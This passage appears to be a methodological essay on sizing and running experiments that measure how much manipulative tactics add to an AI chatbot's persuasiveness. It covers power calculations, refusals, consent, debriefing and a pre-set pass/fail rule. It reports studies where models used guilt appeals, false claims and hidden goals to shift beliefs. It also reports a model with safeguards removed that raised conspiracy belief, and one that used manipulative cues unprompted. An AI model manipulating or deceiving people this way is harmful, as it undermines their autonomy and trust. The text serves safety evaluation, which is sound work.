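A two-way interaction combines the averages of four quarters of the sample, so its standard error is 4*σ*/√*N*. A three-way interaction combines the averages of all eight groups, so its standard error is 8*σ*/√*N*. In general, the standard error is *kσ*/√*N*, where *k* is the number of averages combined (2, 4 or 8).

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real, which is called 80% power. For this, the true effect *δ* has to be 2.8 times its standard error. (Significance at the 5% level takes 1.96 standard errors, and another 0.84 raises the chance of reaching it from 50% to 80%.) Solving for *N* gives

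*N* = (2.8 × *k* × *σ* / *δ*)²

The table applies this formula to the example, with *σ* = 20 points. *k* is also 4 for a comparison between two of the eight groups, because each group contains only an eighth of the participants.

| Quantity | *k* | True size (points) | People needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total effect | 4 | 6 | 1,400 |
| Manipulation, on average | 2 | 2.25 | 2,500 |
| Manipulation in the empathetic, personalized chatbot | 4 | 4 | 3,100 |
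| Interaction of manipulation and empathy | 4 | 2.5 | 8,000 |
| Manipulation in the plain chatbot | 4 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Three-way interaction | 8 | 1 | 200,000 |

The active control group would require additional participants. The numbers might also be higher because the standard deviation of the change in confidence was 23.9 in *Personalized to Persuade*, and using that value instead of 20 raises every figure by about 43%. Adjusting for a good measure of initial opinion can lower them. If this reduced *σ* from 20 to 15, testing the interaction between manipulation and empathy would require about 4,500 people instead of 8,000.

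The interaction in this example is easier to detect than a typical one, because it is larger than the average effect of manipulation. The blog post assumes that an interaction is typically half as large as the main effect. Detecting it then takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect, which is a factor of four because the standard error doubles, multiplied by another factor of four because the effect is half the size. In the example, that would be about 40,000 people.

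The required sample also depends on how one factor's effect changes with the other. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes effects that reverse, disappear or shrink. Suppose manipulation makes an empathetic chatbot 4 points more persuasive. If it makes an unempathetic one 4 points less persuasive, the interaction is 8 points and about 800 people are enough. If it makes no difference to the unempathetic one, the interaction is 4 points and requires about 3,100 people. A smaller effect in the same direction is probably the most common case. If manipulation makes the unempathetic chatbot 2 points more persuasive, the interaction is 2 points and requires about 12,500 people.

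By the same formula, the flood-barrier experiment, with 407 people in a 2 × 2 design, had 80% power to detect an interaction only if it was about 13.3 points or larger (2.8 × 4 × 23.9 / √407). The researchers' own simulation gives nearly the same figure. They reported an interaction of 11.69 points, with a standard error of about 4.75.

A significant result from a small study tends to be an overestimate, because only the larger estimates reach significance. If the true interaction in the flood-barrier experiment were 5 points, a study of that size would find a significant positive interaction about 18% of the time, and those estimates would average about 12 points. The published figure is therefore consistent with a true interaction of around 13 points or with one less than half that size. A larger replication could distinguish between these possibilities.

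### A smaller design

A team that can't recruit 8,000 people can still learn a lot from three groups: the plain chatbot, the empathetic and personalized chatbot, and the second chatbot with manipulation added. In the example, these move people by 8, 10 and 14 points. Of the 6-point difference between the first and third groups, empathy and personalization together account for 2 points, and adding manipulation to the chatbot that people would actually use accounts for 4. About 1,200 people, or 400 per group, would be enough to detect both the 6-point difference and the 4-point effect of manipulation.

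This design can't measure interactions, so it can't show whether empathy or personalization makes manipulation more effective. That limitation is acceptable if the decision concerns only one product.

Large samples also raise an ethical problem, because half the people in the eight groups talk with a manipulative chatbot. Estimating the three-way interaction would expose 100,000 people to manipulation to measure a 1-point difference, and it's hard to think of a decision that would justify this.

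### When the model does not follow its instructions

All these figures hold only if the manipulative versions manipulate and the others don't, and neither is guaranteed. In Google DeepMind's tests, most responses contained no manipulative cues even when Akbulut and colleagues had asked for them, and 8.8% of responses contained some when they hadn't. This makes the two conditions more alike, which shrinks the measured effect.

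Refusals also shrink the measured effect. If the model ignored the instruction in 20% of conversations and behaved like the version without manipulation, the average effect would fall from 2.25 to 1.8 points, and the study would need about 3,900 people instead of 2,500. Refusals can also move belief in the opposite direction. When GPT-4o had to be truthful, it failed to argue for the conspiracy theory in 14.8% of conversations and often argued against it instead, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points.

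Dropping the refusals would be a mistake. A model might refuse mainly when users describe their views in an extreme way, so the people left in the manipulation group would differ from those in the comparison group. Costello and colleagues kept everyone in their main analysis and tried to avoid this problem in a second one. They checked whether the model in each conversation would also have complied with the opposite instruction, so that they could compare people for whom it would have argued in either direction. This works fairly well because participants wrote the description in their first message before the model said anything.

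### Consent and correction

Participants can't consent properly if they know nothing about the manipulation, but a detailed warning could put them on their guard. Most researchers settle for a general statement. The consent form used by Costello and colleagues said that information in the study might not be accurate, and participants knew that they were talking with an AI. In the street-closure experiment, the form could add that the chatbot may apply emotional pressure. Everyone should read the same form, so that differences between the groups can't come from different warnings. Still, the warning might weaken manipulation more than honest argument, in which case the experiment would underestimate the effect of manipulation on people who haven't been warned.

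Researchers should also explain the deception to participants afterwards. Participants in Google DeepMind's tests watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a comprehension quiz. *Personalized to Persuade* skipped this step, judging the risk to be low because the city, the flood barrier and the budget were all fictional. That is a fair argument about participants' opinions, but it overlooks what they may have learned about AI, since they left without finding out that an assistant they had rated as fairly honest had secretly argued for one side.

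Telling people that they were misled may not be enough to undo the effect, so Costello and colleagues used two steps. First, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read that the AI may have used false information. Then they talked with a second model that had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. In the study with a model whose safeguards had been removed, average belief rose by 13.6 points and then fell by 19.2, to below where it had started.

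Ending below the starting point is a benefit for conspiracy theories, since the researchers' fact-checks rated 91% of them as false, but it would be a problem for the street closures. No opinion on the closures is the correct one, and a correction that left people more opposed than before would be another influence they hadn't asked for. The debriefing should therefore correct only the false statement about the council's timetable, explain the guilt appeals, and offer the best arguments on both sides. The researchers should also ask participants for a third rating to check that they end up near where they began.

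The debriefing should correct participants' trust in AI as well as their opinions about the topic. In the study with the unsafeguarded model, participants' trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the model argued for the conspiracy and by 0.37 points when it argued against it. People who quit halfway also need the debriefing, because they may have left just after the manipulation upset them.

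### Low stakes and real behaviour

Low-stakes topics protect participants but make the results less relevant to the situations people worry about. An invented topic is safest but is a poor choice for testing empathy, because few people have feelings about a fictional city. Street closures are a compromise, since people have real but mostly mild feelings about traffic, and nobody is badly harmed by changing their mind in either direction.

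The experiment should measure behaviour as well as opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes the most were not the ones that got the most people to sign a petition. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero. A factorial experiment that measured only opinion could therefore show that manipulation has little effect on it and miss a considerable effect on what people do.

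That study also shows a weakness of recruiting only undecided people. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among those who already did. Guilt and false urgency might work mainly by getting supporters to act, and the street-closure experiment could detect this only if its sample included some supporters.

Yes-or-no outcomes usually need larger samples. If about 40% of people sign, the standard deviation is 49 percentage points. Detecting an average increase of 5 percentage points from manipulation would take about 3,000 people, and an interaction of the same size about 12,000.

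A real petition also turns an experiment on manipulation into actual political influence. Researchers can avoid this by making the action harmless, as Costello and colleagues did by asking people to write social media posts without publishing them. Or they can let people take a real action, give them the chance to withdraw it after the debriefing, and send off signatures only from those who confirm. Counting the withdrawals would also show how many people regret the action once they know how the chatbot got them to take it.

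Mock posts can be informative too. In the final study by Costello and colleagues, arguments for and against conspiracy theories changed beliefs by similar amounts, except with GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories. But arguments against the theories had a much larger effect on what people said they would post than arguments for them.

### Following people up

To measure how long the effect of manipulation lasts, researchers would have to delay the debriefing until a follow-up weeks later, leaving people in the meantime with opinions they were manipulated into holding. The best solution is probably to debrief the manipulation groups immediately and use the follow-up to check that the correction has lasted. Researchers can use the other groups to measure how long ordinary persuasion by the same chatbot lasts.

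Even then, the follow-up may be hard to interpret. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events. One to two months later, effects on belief in other conspiracy theories appeared in some analyses but not in others.

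Small effects also take many more people to detect once they fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's effect faded from 12.9 to 1.9 points. If the effect of manipulation faded in the same proportion, its average would fall from 2.25 points to 0.33, and detecting it would take 46 times as many people, or about 114,000. A follow-up of realistic size could show whether the 14-point effect of the full version had lasted, but not how much of the remaining effect was due to manipulation.

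### A decision rule fixed in advance

An experiment with this many comparisons gives researchers a lot of freedom to choose a conclusion after seeing the results. The eight groups yield three average effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. If none of these seven effects were real, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95⁷). The blog post describes interactions as an escape route for researchers who don't find the main effect they hoped for.

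Publishing the plan before collecting data helps. Costello and colleagues registered three of their four studies in advance and labelled all the results of the other one exploratory. A safety evaluation should go further and state beforehand which result leads to which decision. A rule for the street-closure experiment might name the effect of manipulation in the empathetic, personalized chatbot as the main outcome and set a threshold of 2 points, roughly what an instruction to use facts added in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments:

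- If the whole 95% interval is above 2 points, the chatbot fails.
- If the whole interval is below 2 points, it passes this part of the test.
- If the interval includes 2 points, the result is unresolved, and the developer treats it as a fail until there are more data.

The threshold is a value judgment, and someone other than the developer should probably set it. Unresolved results count as failures because otherwise a developer could pass by running a small study with a wide interval.

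This rule needs more people than the earlier calculation suggests. With 3,100 participants and an estimate of 4 points, the interval would run from 1.2 to 6.8. The effect would be statistically significant, but the verdict would be "unresolved". The eight-group experiment would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of an interval entirely above 2. An experiment with only the two groups the rule compares would need about 3,100.

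Manipulation that fails still does process harm, so the rule needs a second part about the model's behaviour. For instance, the chatbot could also fail if more than 5% of its responses contain manipulative tactics when nobody asked for them. The 8.8% rate in Google DeepMind's tests would exceed that limit, although the prompt there gave the model a hidden goal.

Finally, the rule has to specify whether it applies to the model as released or with its safeguards removed. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it tried in only 21.4% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points. GPT-5.2 would easily pass a test of the released model. But most of that result comes from refusals, so it is little evidence of how persuasive the model would be if someone bypassed its safeguards.
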